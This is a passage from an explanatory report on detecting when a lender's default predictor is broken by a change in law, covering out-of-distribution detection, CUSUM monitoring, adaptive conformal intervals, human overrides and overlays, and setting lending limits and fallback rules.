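Fang and colleagues show that even when ordinary and novel inputs don't overlap, detection still fails for a broad range of detectors with limited complexity. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) removed the limit on complexity and let the number of training cases needed vary between distributions, but still found that detection is not learnable in general. They did find conditions that make it learnable, such as a minimum distance between ordinary and novel inputs, or no overlap between them and a smoothly varying density for one of the two groups.

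Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard neural networks, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite, provided that ordinary and novel inputs don't overlap. With a finite number, a large enough training set will include every ordinary input, so an algorithm can treat anything else as novel. The lender's single yes-or-no input is finite, but both of its values already occur in the training data, so no applicant can count as novel. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

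### How well current detectors work

Li and colleagues argue that practical detectors also fail because they don't measure what their users want to know. A confidence score measures how sure the predictor is about which known label applies. The lender's flagged applicants score only 70%, although the training data contain thousands of them. A distance score measures how unfamiliar an input's features are, but a predictor learns only the features it needs for its own task. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a random novel input is scored as more unusual than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

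Even a perfect estimate of the density of ordinary inputs isn't enough to identify novel ones. Suppose ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, novel inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary density is the same at −2 and 2, but values near 2 are about seven times as common among novel inputs as among ordinary ones, while values near −2 are about 400 times less common. A detector needs the ratio of the two densities, which ordinary data alone can't provide.

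Detection improves slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on both ordinary and novel images, which gives a rough upper limit for any detector that uses a model's features. Even with the largest model they tested, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on a difficult set. Training the predictor to be unsure about a sample of outliers improved detection of many new classes but cut accuracy by over 10% on harmless variations of familiar images.

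Results from 2026 show that detectors still struggle to reject novel images that resemble ordinary ones. The detectors in the table treat the 1,000 ImageNet categories as ordinary and must reject images from other, similar categories. The last column gives the share of novel images that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary images.

| Detector | Novel images | AUROC | Novel images accepted |
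|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | SSB-hard | 72.1% | 74.5% |
| Scale, which adjusts the network's internal signals | SSB-hard | 77.4% | 67.7% |
| Confidence score | NINCO | 80.0% | 56.9% |
| Scale | NINCO | 85.4% | 51.8% |
| Detector that also uses text | NINCO | 84.2% | 60.9% |

The last row comes from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) and the others from *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). The papers use different underlying models, so the rows aren't a precise ranking of the methods. In every row, the detector accepts more than half of the novel images.

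Much higher published figures can be misleading because developers often fit a detector on half of a novel dataset and test it on the other half. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tested detectors on datasets not used in fitting. For a linear detector fitted to a network's features, the average AUROC on ImageNet fell from 98.9% to 91.7%. On CIFAR-100, another image collection, it fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the 80.8% achieved by a score that required no fitting. The detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset caused no such drop.

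A lender that tunes a monitor on past rule changes runs the same risk. It should leave one whole change at a time out of the tuning and test the monitor on that change, because testing on other months of a change used for tuning would show little about whether the monitor can detect a new one.

Image benchmarks are also a poor guide to how well a detector will work on a lender's records. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) provides 2,446 tabular datasets for testing outlier detection, up from 57 in the previous standard benchmark. These datasets are closer to lending records, but they test whether a detector can find unusual rows, and the collection law doesn't produce any.

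### Counting defaults

A monitor that uses outcomes escapes the two-worlds argument, because the outcomes differ between the two worlds. A standard choice is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. For each loan whose outcome y is known, the lender updates

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + ln[P₁(y) / P₀(y)])

and raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. P₀ is the probability of the outcome if nothing has changed, and P₁ is its probability after the change the lender wants to detect.

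With default rates of 2% before the change and 6% after it, each default adds ln(6/2) = 1.10 to the sum and each repayment subtracts 0.042. While the true rate is 2%, the sum falls by an average of 0.019 per loan and keeps returning to zero. When the rate becomes 6%, the sum rises by an average of 0.027 per loan.

A higher threshold h gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay in detecting a change. On average, at least eʰ loans pass between false alarms, and the delay after a change is roughly h/0.027 loans. The lender makes about 300 loans a day, which gives the following figures.

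| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Loans needed to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | At least 10,000 loans, or 1 month | About 340, or 1.1 days of lending |
| 13.8 | At least 1 million loans, or 9 years | About 520, or 1.7 days |
| 18.4 | At least 100 million loans, or 900 years | About 690, or 2.3 days |

When the change is this large, a higher threshold makes false alarms rare and delays detection only slightly. Choosing a threshold is harder when the change is small. The half-price settlement scheme at first raised defaults only from 2% to 2.5%. With the middle threshold and a CUSUM designed for that rise, detection would take about 23,000 loans, or two and a half months of lending.

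Dudley and colleagues, whose transformers infer a change from recent examples, note that CUSUM has known optimality properties but that classical methods like it usually require the user to specify a model in advance. If the lender sets P₁ for a rate of 6%, the CUSUM tends back towards zero whenever the true rate is below about 3.7%, so it could miss a lasting rise to 3%. The lender should set P₁ for the smallest rise it would act on.

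A change can also go undetected if its effects on outcomes cancel out. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a large shift that leaves a monitor's p-values perfectly uniform, even though the monitor scores each case with the true probability of its outcome. For the lender, a law might cause 100 more defaults among young borrowers and 100 fewer among old ones, leaving the total at 180. Counting defaults separately for each age group would reveal this, but each extra count adds false alarms.

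The lender also never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. If a new law made flagged applicants much more likely to repay, the lender would keep rejecting them and could not detect the mistake from its default count.

### The wait for outcomes

The collection law leads to 540 defaults among the first month's 9,000 loans instead of the expected 180. The standard deviation from chance alone is √(9,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 13.3, so the excess is about 27 standard deviations, and anyone who saw the figure would know that something had changed.

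The lender gets the figure late. Suppose the law covers only new loans and the lender learns each loan's outcome after 12 months. By the time the first month's outcomes are complete, the lender has made 108,000 loans under the new law, which will produce 4,320 more defaults than it expected. It will have lost about $8.4 million on these loans instead of earning the $18.8 million it expected. If the lender stops lending when it finds out, it saves $0.70 million for each month sooner that it does so. Moving from the highest threshold in the CUSUM table to the lowest detects the change about a day sooner, which saves about $28,000.

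A 12-month delay is short for consumer credit, where Solozobov gives a range of 12 to 36 months. For fraud, the range is 30 to 180 days. *STUDD* (2021) points out that most methods for detecting concept drift track a model's performance and assume that outcomes are available immediately after each prediction.

In some fields, a model's owner can get outcomes sooner by paying people to label a sample of the data. *Time to Retrain?* describes detectors that need outcomes for only part of the data. This works for a model that recognises cars in photographs, because people can check the photographs immediately, but not for a model that predicts whether a borrower will default next year, because nobody can know the outcome yet.

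### Early indicators

The lender can track an event that usually precedes default, such as a late borrower failing to catch up. Under the old law, 630 of each month's 9,000 borrowers fall behind, and 450 of them catch up after a call. Under the new law only 90 catch up, so the share drops from 71% to 14%. Suppose late borrowers first miss a payment within three months, and the lender can see a month later whether they have caught up. It then has a clear warning after four months, when it has made 36,000 loans that will lead to 1,440 extra defaults. If the law also covers existing loans, the warning comes within about a month, because borrowers who were already behind stop catching up.

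The number of borrowers who fall behind is available even earlier, but it would mislead the lender. Before the law, 180 of 630 late borrowers (29%) defaulted. As long as borrowers who were paying on time don't react to the law, 630 still fall behind, so the lender would still forecast 180 defaults, but 86% of late borrowers now default. The 29% rate is itself a small predictor fitted under the old law, and the new law causes a relationship shift in it too.

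Every early indicator depends on such an assumption. The table lists several monitoring methods and their weaknesses, adapted from Solozobov to the lender's case.

| Early indicator | What it assumes | After the collection law |
|---|---|---|
| Late borrowers who catch up | Those who don't catch up soon will default | Falls from 71% to 14% |
| Borrowers who fall behind | The same share of them will default as before | No change at first |
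| Disagreement between two predictors | The change affects their outputs differently | No change, since both use the same old inputs |
| The predictor's confidence | Wrong forecasts come with low confidence | No change |
| Outcomes estimated by a second model | The second model is still accurate | No change if it was fitted under the old law |

The lender can choose indicators by tracing how a law would affect repayment, as in the audit of its training window. A ban on calls affects borrowers who are already late, so its effect appears first in the share of them who catch up. The settlement scheme gives borrowers a reason to miss payments on purpose, so the number who fall behind changes first. A lender that tracks both indicators can detect the effect of either law early.

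A rule change can also erase the indicator that a monitoring system relies on. During the on-ramp for US student loans, missed payments stayed off credit files for a year. An early-warning system that used those files would have recorded almost no late student loans, however many borrowers missed payments. A lender's own payment records are safer, because a change in credit reporting doesn't alter them.

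### Intervals that widen after misses

Another approach is to attach a range to each forecast and widen it when the forecasts go wrong. *Conformal prediction* builds such ranges from past errors. If 90% of past forecasts missed by no more than 22 defaults, a lender that forecasts 180 defaults for the next month gives a range of 158 to 202. The range will contain the outcome about 90% of the time if the new month is exchangeable with the old ones, a condition that a new law breaks. Months are exchangeable when their order makes no difference to their probabilities.

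Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, name new legislation as one cause of such breaks in financial markets. Their method replaces the fixed target miss rate α with a working value that changes after every outcome:

α(next) = α(now) + γ × (α − miss).

Here miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the step size. A lower working value gives a wider range. With α = 0.1 and their choice of γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working value by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels nine hits, which pushes the long-run miss rate towards 10%.

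This works whatever the data do. After T forecasts, the average miss rate differs from 10% by at most

(0.9 + γ) / (T × γ),

which is 181/T for γ = 0.005. The guarantee is slow, since it takes 18,100 forecasts to bring the difference below one percentage point. In practice the method did much better. Gibbs and Candès forecast the daily volatility of 12 shares and show four for which fixed ranges had clearly failed. The adaptive ranges kept close to 90% coverage on all four, including shares in Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. However, the paper measures coverage over two-year windows, so it doesn't show how many of the first days of the crisis the ranges missed.

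The method would be less useful to the lender, which learns its defaults after a year, whereas a share's volatility is known the next day. The range can't widen until the first miss is recorded, so for those 12 months it would still run from 158 to 202 while the true number was 540. After that, with γ = 0.005 and one forecast a month, it would take 23 misses in a row for the working value to fall below zero and the range to become infinitely wide. A γ of 0.05 would cut this to three misses but make the range swing between too narrow and too wide in normal times. The new errors of 360 defaults would also enter the record of past errors and might widen the range sooner, but they arrive after the same delay.

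Average coverage also does not limit when misses happen. A 10% miss rate over ten years of monthly forecasts allows 12 misses, and all 12 could fall in the year after the collection law.

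## Where human review helps

The usual reason for having someone check a model's forecasts is that people can act on information its inputs leave out. A lawyer can read the collection law on the day it passes, whereas an adaptive range can widen only after outcomes arrive.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone then learns that the professor has just broken his leg, which makes the forecast worthless. The formula has no input for broken legs because they are so rare that the data behind it may not contain one.

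But people also see broken-leg exceptions where there are none. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the 1996 preface, in which Meehl counts 136 later studies comparing informal judgement with statistical formulas. Informal judgement was more accurate in no more than 5% of them. Those studies compared people with formulas, though, and did not test letting people correct a formula.

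The cost of a false broken leg depends on the decision. Suppose 90 of the invented lender's 9,000 unflagged applicants each month have a hidden problem, such as a job they are about to lose, and half of them will default. Rejecting all 90 would save $256,500. A loan officer who reads the files finds all 90 but also rejects 900 other people for reasons unrelated to repayment. Those 900 would have earned the lender about $205 each on average, so the mistakes cost $184,000, and the officer still adds about $72,000 a month before salary. Leaving salary aside, the reviews would break even at almost 14 false broken legs for every real one.

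Approving people whom the predictor rejects leaves far less room for error. When the officer lends to a flagged applicant, the lender earns an average of $174 if the applicant is really as safe as an unflagged one, but loses $1,590 if the applicant carries the usual 30% risk. The officer has to be right in about 90% of these cases for the lender to break even.

### Reviewing a case, a group or the predictor

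A new law affects every applicant at once, but each file still looks ordinary. One person who reads the statute and knows how the lender collects its debts could see the problem in a day. An officer who reads 9,000 unflagged files after the collection law will learn no more than an input monitor does. Reading all 10,000 applications at five minutes each would occupy about five full-time employees, and they would not find the law either.

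An *override* replaces the predictor's output in a single case, while an *overlay*, like those banks used during the pandemic, applies to a whole group of cases. A reviewer can also ask whether the lender should still use the predictor.

| Kind of review | After the collection law | After the reporting law |
|---|---|---|
| Override of one case | No help, since every file looks ordinary | Can catch missed payments that still appear in bank statements |
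| Overlay on a group | Raises the forecast for unflagged applicants from 2% to about 6% | Raises it from 2% to 4.29% |
| Review of the predictor's use | Can stop lending or change the price | Can replace the lost flag with another source |

After the reporting law, having officers read files can save the lender money if they have a second source of information. Suppose the lender may lawfully use bank statements, and reading an application with its statements costs $20. Checking all 9,800 unflagged applications would then cost $196,000 a month. The lender saves $1,590 for each person with a deleted flag whom the officers find, so they need to find at least 124 of the 800 to cover the cost.

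### Overriding single cases

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a second source to correct a faulty prediction tool. They answer a hotline for reports of abuse and neglect and decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child would later be removed from home or reported again. A technical fault then set some inputs to zero, which made some scores too low or too high, although most were right or nearly right.

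In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but about 30% of the rest. This appears to have been good judgement, since more than half of the investigated reports with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated reports in that range.

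Workers were not as good at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale, where the county required a supervisor's approval to leave a report uninvestigated. Workers investigated 66% of the reports in this top range, and 57% of those placed there by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the working conditions, so they can only suggest why the overrides worked. The workers heard the call and could still look up the family's records, which contained the correct values. They had also learned to make these decisions before they had the tool. Yet they apparently corrected individual scores without finding the common fault behind the errors. The tool did not display its inputs, and the researchers think displaying them might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged workers from checking the original records.

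Bail judges did much worse in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. A strict judge will see fewer released defendants miss court or commit crimes simply by releasing fewer people, so the study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

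That comparison requires knowing what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe. The city assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The economists could therefore estimate the missing outcomes by extrapolating from judges who released more people.

Angelova and colleagues found that when judges overrode an algorithm, the rate of missed court dates and new arrests rose by 2.4 percentage points on average. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same main result.

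The best judges resembled the others in age, politics and years of experience, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often and for defendants who seemed similar. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

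A court or lender therefore has to pick reviewers by their measured results rather than by seniority. But the study averages over ordinary cases, so it doesn't show how well the same judges would do just after a bail reform. A judge who knew that a reform had added text-message reminders could correct an outdated tool. The reminders would help nearly every defendant, though, so an overlay would apply that knowledge more evenly than hundreds of separate overrides.

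Laboratory evidence helps reconcile the two field studies. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. It did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) describes one task in which AI alone identified fake reviews with 73% accuracy, and letting people make the final decision lowered the accuracy.

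These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so their AI systems are far behind current ones. Better systems probably leave fewer tasks in which a person's correction helps. But when a law changes, a loan officer may become more accurate than a model that outperformed every officer a month earlier, though only if the officer knows about the new law.

### Adjusting a whole group

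Companies that make or sell goods have long adjusted forecasts by hand. A computer forecasts demand for each product, and planners then change the figure to allow for exceptional events they expect. Each forecast covers all of a product's customers, so the adjustment is closer to an overlay than to a judge's override.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) uses more than 60,000 forecasts collected from four supply-chain companies. In three of the four, human adjustments to the forecasts improved accuracy on average. How much an adjustment helped depended heavily on its size and direction.

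| Adjustment | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Larger | Greater average improvement |
| Smaller | Often made the forecast worse |
| Downward | More likely to improve the forecast |
| Upward | Much less likely to improve it, and more often in the wrong direction |

The size of an adjustment probably matters because a planner needs a specific reason to make a large change, whereas small changes can be mere tinkering. Petropoulos (2016) cites a figure from the same research showing that planners at one organisation adjusted 91% of the forecasts examined, and real exceptions can't be that common. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) call the use of adjustments excessive and ask readers whether halving the number would affect accuracy.

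The upward errors suggest optimism, since planners hope for high sales. A lender's staff are tempted to err downward, because they hope for fewer defaults. An overlay that raises the default forecast from 2% to 6% resembles the adjustments that Fildes and colleagues found worked best, because it is large, unwelcome and based on a specific law. However, their evidence comes from product demand, not lending.

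Banks use overlays on a much larger scale. The international accounting standard IFRS 9 requires them to set money aside for the loan losses they expect and to take account of forward-looking information. The ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024) examined how 51 banks did this for risks missing from their historical data. The ECB first asked them in November 2022 about energy supply, supply chains, the environment, inflation and geopolitics. It asked again a year later and added high interest rates.

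| How the bank treated the risk | Share of banks, depending on the risk | The ECB's view |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay added after the model has run | 53–76% | Best available, if the method is sound |
| Changes to the model's inputs or parameters only | 2–10% | Acceptable where the data allow it |
| Existing model, driven by forecasts for the whole economy | 12–21% | Too crude |
| No treatment | 2–33% | Least acceptable |

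The ECB considers whole-economy forecasts too crude because a trade war could bankrupt exporters without reducing national output. It also advises against adding a new risk to a statistical model without enough data, since this makes the model worse at forecasting the risks it already handles. Overlays accounted for about a quarter of the money the banks had set aside against loans in good standing, and the share showed no sign of falling.

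Many overlays had serious faults. A third of the banks lacked a sound process for handling information and relied too heavily on subjective judgement. Some used one "umbrella" overlay for many different risks, so nobody could tell which risk the money covered. Others added a lump sum to their total expected losses without deciding which loans had become riskier. IFRS 9 requires banks to set aside more for a loan whose risk has risen significantly, but only 49% of banks let their overlays affect that classification, even in part.

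The invented lender could make the same mistake after the collection law. Each month, the 360 defaults above its forecast cost it $2.27 million in losses and missed earnings. If it reserved that amount but left the 2% forecast unchanged, it would keep making 9,000 loans a month that lose an average of $78 each. An overlay on the default rate would change the lending decision too. Over the range of default rates from its trial, 5.3% to 6.7%, the lender would have to earn between $336 and $431 per repaid loan to break even, instead of the current $300.

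Overlays also let managers adjust reported profits. The ECB found that banks with higher profits before provisions had larger overlays, which suggests that some set aside more in good years to smooth their results. The provisions from their models didn't rise with profits, as they should have if profitable banks were simply making riskier loans. The consultancy d-fine, which advises banks on provisioning, reports in *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026) that some European banks still hold general adjustments at 50% to 60% of their pandemic peak.

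Pressure from the ECB raised the share of banks that made provisions for climate and environmental risks from 16% to 55% in a year. However, the review assessed the banks' methods but did not compare their overlays with later defaults, so it can't show whether the overlays made the forecasts more accurate.

### When review is worth the cost

Human review is most likely to help when the reviewer has information that the model lacks, such as a bank statement, a telephone call or the text of a bill. The lender should be able to identify that information before asking anyone to check forecasts. Reviewing the same inputs again is more likely to add noise.

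If reviewers record a reason for each change, the change can be checked later. The entry should name the fact, its source and whether it should raise or lower the forecast. "The applicant's employer closed on Friday" gives a fact that can be checked, unlike "the file feels weak". If many officers record the same fact, it is no longer an exception, and the lender should replace their overrides with an overlay or a new input. In Allegheny County, a log of cases in which workers noted that a family's record contradicted the score might have exposed the fault sooner.

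An overlay also needs a reason and a date when it ends unless someone renews it. The lender could review its overlay for the collection law after four months, when it sees how many late borrowers have caught up. It could then refit the predictor once the first loans have run for a year.

Feedback on rejections is harder to get, but the lender can get it by approving a random tenth of the applicants whom officers want to reject. In the earlier example, an officer rejects 990 people a month, so the lender would make 99 of these loans a month, or 1,188 a year. If the officer has no skill, about 24 of these borrowers will default. If the officer finds all 90 hidden problems each month, about 70 will. The test would cost roughly $87,000 a year with the skilled officer and would earn money with the unskilled one. The lender could then stop the unskilled officer's overrides.

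Time also limits what reviewers can do. The workers in Allegheny County could examine the records behind a score, but an officer who has to clear a file every minute can do little except accept the score. The lender would do better to spend its review time on a few files where officers have extra information, and on reading proposed laws.

Someone outside the team that runs the predictor should help decide whether to keep using it. The ECB found that 44% of the banks had no clear division of tasks and little or no involvement from finance and business staff. This left the decision mainly to risk departments, which may focus on the risks their models can measure. For the collection law, the lender needs a lawyer who can say what the law bans and a debt collector who can say how many people pay only after a call. They only need to judge whether defaults will rise above the break-even rate of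 4.76%, not forecast the exact rate.

### Automation bias and lost skill

People often follow a tool's recommendation even when they have information that contradicts it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Time pressure and complicated tasks make it worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the tool didn't flag it, from errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation. The collection law makes errors of omission likely because the predictor flags nothing unusual.

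Human review does not always correct for a change in a tool. In June 2017, the tool that advised US immigration officers on whom to detain stopped recommending release. It then recommended detention in many more cases, but officers overrode that advice only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who chose release. Some officers may have taken the change as a new policy to obey, so the episode is not clear evidence of misplaced trust in the tool.

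People may also defer to a tool to protect themselves. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed it can more easily defend the decision if the defendant commits a crime.

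Public scrutiny doesn't reliably improve human review. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before a vote, judges facing re-election followed more of an algorithm's recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct by released defendants hardly changed.

The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*, in which people stop using a tool after seeing it fail. A rule change could cause both errors in turn. For the first year after the collection law, the lender's staff might trust the 2% forecast because it had been right for so long. When the 540 defaults appeared, they might decide the predictor was useless and start lending to flagged applicants too. The forecast would be wrong, but flagged applicants would still be much riskier than unflagged ones. Even if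 the default rate among flagged applicants stayed at 30%, lending to all 10,000 applicants would raise the monthly loss from $0.70 million to $2.29 million.

People who use a predictor for a long time can also lose the skill needed to correct it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether hotline workers hired after the tool was introduced would correct it as well as experienced workers did, but they can't tell from their data. The lender could preserve the skill by having officers assess a random sample of applications before they see the predictor's output. Comparing those assessments with later repayments would also show which officers should be allowed to override the predictor, though only after the loans have run for a year.

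## Setting the terms of deployment

A lender that knows which laws would break its predictor should still decide, well before such a law passes, how much business may depend on the forecast. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, warns that people who use a model are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. The invented lender's sales staff, for example, have little reason to question a 2% default forecast that lets them make 9,000 loans a month.

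### A limit on exposure

The lender can calculate how much it may safely lend while the effect of a law is unknown:

loans per month = loss it can bear / (loss per loan × months until a warning).

Suppose the lender can bear a loss of $1 million. If the collection law costs it $78 per loan and a warning takes three months, it can make at most about 4,270 loans a month. If the warning takes 12 months, the limit falls to about 1,070. If the lender can't cover its costs at that volume, it should not rely on the predictor alone.

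A lender that follows legislation can wait until the day a law takes effect to apply this limit. Otherwise, it can't know when that day is, so it would have to apply the limit all the time and give up more than half its loans.

Courts and hospitals can do the same calculation by counting wrongly detained people or missed patients instead of dollars. Someone then has to say how many of these mistakes are acceptable and justify that number to people who never agreed to the risk.

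### The lender's choice under a collection law

Suppose the collection law has passed and applies only to new loans. It bans calls to late borrowers but allows text messages, and nobody knows whether texts work as well. If they do, the law is harmless and 2% of unflagged borrowers default. If they don't, 6% default. With a probability q that the law is harmful, the average result per loan is

(1 − q) × 174 − q × 78 = 174 − 252 × q dollars.

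The lender could wait 12 months for outcomes, or watch the share of late borrowers who catch up. Complete figures for the first month's loans take four months, but a drop from 71% to 14% is large enough to see in the first few dozen late borrowers, and the lender can have their data within three months. The table shows the result of lending over the first 12 months, assuming the lender returns to full volume or stops as soon as it has the answer.

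| Choice | If the law is harmless | If the law is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Full volume for 12 months | $18.79 million gain | $8.42 million loss |
| Full volume, with a decision at three months | $18.79 million gain | $2.11 million loss |
| Half volume for three months, then a decision | $16.44 million gain | $1.05 million loss |
| 300 loans a month for three months, then a decision | $14.25 million gain | $0.07 million loss |
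| No lending | 0 | 0 |

Watching the early indicator saves $6.32 million if the law is harmful and costs almost nothing if it isn't. Halving the volume is harder to justify. It means giving up 13,500 loans, which costs $2.35 million if the law is harmless and saves $1.05 million if it is harmful. It pays on average only if

78 × q > 174 × (1 − q),

so the lender must think harm more than 69% likely.

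Even then, cutting back to a small pilot is better on average than half volume. Every loan has the same expected result, so if cutting half of them improves the total, cutting nearly all of them improves it more. The lender should keep the pilot because without new loans it has no late borrowers to watch. Each month's 300 loans would produce about 21 late borrowers. About 15 of them would catch up if texts work, and three if they don't. The pilot is better than a complete stop unless harm is more than 99% likely. Half volume makes sense for a lender that couldn't survive a loss of $2.11 million but could survive half of it.

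The lender could also test texts on 50 late borrowers before the law starts, as in its earlier trial. This would cost up to about $180,000. If the lender thinks harm is 50% likely, a reliable answer would save $2.11 million half the time, or $1.05 million on average.

The 69% depends on a few of the invented figures.

| Assumption | Probability of harm above which lending less pays |
|---|---|
| As above | 69% |
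| A harmful law raises defaults to 5.3% | 84% |
| A harmful law raises defaults to 6.7% | 59% |
| Each default costs $9,000 instead of $6,000 | 31% |
| If the law is harmless, each refused applicant costs a further $100 in future business | 78% |

The cost of a default matters most here, because a higher cost both shrinks the profit in the good case and deepens the loss in the bad one. The number of loans and the length of the wait do not affect the threshold, since they multiply the possible cost and the possible saving equally, but they do determine how much the lender can lose.

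### Choosing which loans to make

If the lender can tell which borrowers depend on calls, it can do better than cut its volume across the board. Suppose 3,000 of the 9,000 unflagged applicants have repaid an earlier loan without falling behind, and 90 of them fall behind on the new loan, compared with 540 of the other 6,000. Suppose also that late borrowers in both groups are equally likely to default.

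| Applicants | Loans per month | Result per loan, harmless law | Result per loan, harmful law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning borrowers | 3,000 | $246 gain | $138 gain |
| Everyone else | 6,000 | $138 gain | $186 loss |

Lending to the returning borrowers is profitable under either law. Lending less to everyone else raises expected profit once the law is more than 43% likely to be harmful. If the law is harmful, a lender that serves only returning borrowers earns $414,000 a month, while one that serves all 9,000 loses $702,000.

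This rule can serve as a fallback because it doesn't rely on calls. Even if all 90 late borrowers defaulted, the default rate would be 3%, below the break-even rate of 4.76%. The rule would fail only if about 53 of the other 2,910 borrowers also stopped paying because they no longer feared a call.

A fallback should be simple enough to check by hand, but a simple fallback isn't necessarily safe. "Lend to anyone without a flag" is simple, yet the collection law breaks both it and the predictor. The lender should compare the fallback with its list of rules and confirm that the same law wouldn't affect both the fallback and the predictor.

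### A person, a map and dated triggers

One named person, with a deputy, should follow the laws that affect the predictor and have the authority to lower the lending limit. The 2011 guidance similarly says that people who challenge models achieve little without the influence to get problems fixed.

That person keeps a map of which inputs and outcomes each rule affects. It starts from the audit of the training window and adds, for each rule, where to look for changes, who responds to them and how. It should also list every other model that relies on the same rule. If the lender also uses the 2% default rate to set prices and reserves, one new law makes all three calculations wrong.

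Banks have long had a partial version of such a map. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) recommended a chronology log, a record of events relevant to lending, and observed that many banks didn't keep one. The FDIC, the US deposit insurer, tells examiners in its credit-card manual (2024) to assess such records of changes in lending standards. These logs help explain a bad result afterwards, but for a rule change the lender also needs entries for future events.

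The triggers should follow the dates of the law, because its effects take months to show.

| Event | What the lender does |
|---|---|
| A committee approves the bill | Runs the trial and tests the fallback |
| The bill passes | Records the start date and which loans the law covers |
| The law takes effect | Switches to the fallback, plus a pilot of 300 other loans a month |
| Three months of pilot results | Returns to full volume or stops the pilot |
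| Complete outcomes after 12 months | Refits the predictor and tests it for return |

Many bills never pass, so only cheap steps belong at the top of the table. If the lender stopped lending whenever a committee approved a bill, each false alarm would cost it $1.57 million a month. The switch away from the predictor on the start date should go ahead unless someone gives a signed reason to cancel it. If the switch needed a signature to go ahead, one missed email would leave the predictor running.

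If a law also covers existing loans, the lender must act earlier. Up to 108,000 loans from the past year would still be running when the law starts, and decisions about new applicants could not change them. The lender should therefore apply the fallback from the day the bill passes to any loan that will still be running when the law starts.

### Returning the predictor to service

In 1997 the OCC estimated that a new scorecard took 12 to 24 months to develop and validate, and that a loan's quality normally took up to 18 to 24 months to become apparent. While they wait for a replacement model, banks can raise the minimum score, lend to a narrower group or, if they have good evidence that the change is small and brief, do nothing. The invented lender can't raise a minimum score because its predictor has only one input, so it needs to lend to a narrower group.

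The test for returning a model to use should check the level of defaults as well as the ranking of borrowers. The OCC describes a case where a score of 200 once meant 60 good accounts for every bad one and now means 30. The model's developers might still call it valid because higher scores indicate safer borrowers, but the share of bad accounts at that score has almost doubled.

For the invented lender, a return test could use the 900 pilot loans. If their true default rate were at break-even, about 43 would default, and there would be only about a 1 in 20 chance of 32 or fewer defaults. The lender could therefore treat the law as harmless only if no more than 32 of the loans default. Under the harmful law, it would expect about 69 defaults, because the pilot leaves out returning borrowers, who fall behind less often.

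If the lender has refitted the predictor, the 2011 guidance also suggests comparing the old and new versions against the same outcomes. The lender should use loans that played no part in the refit for this comparison. If the new version isn't more accurate, it needs more work before it replaces the old one. Someone who didn't build either version should approve the predictor's return to use.

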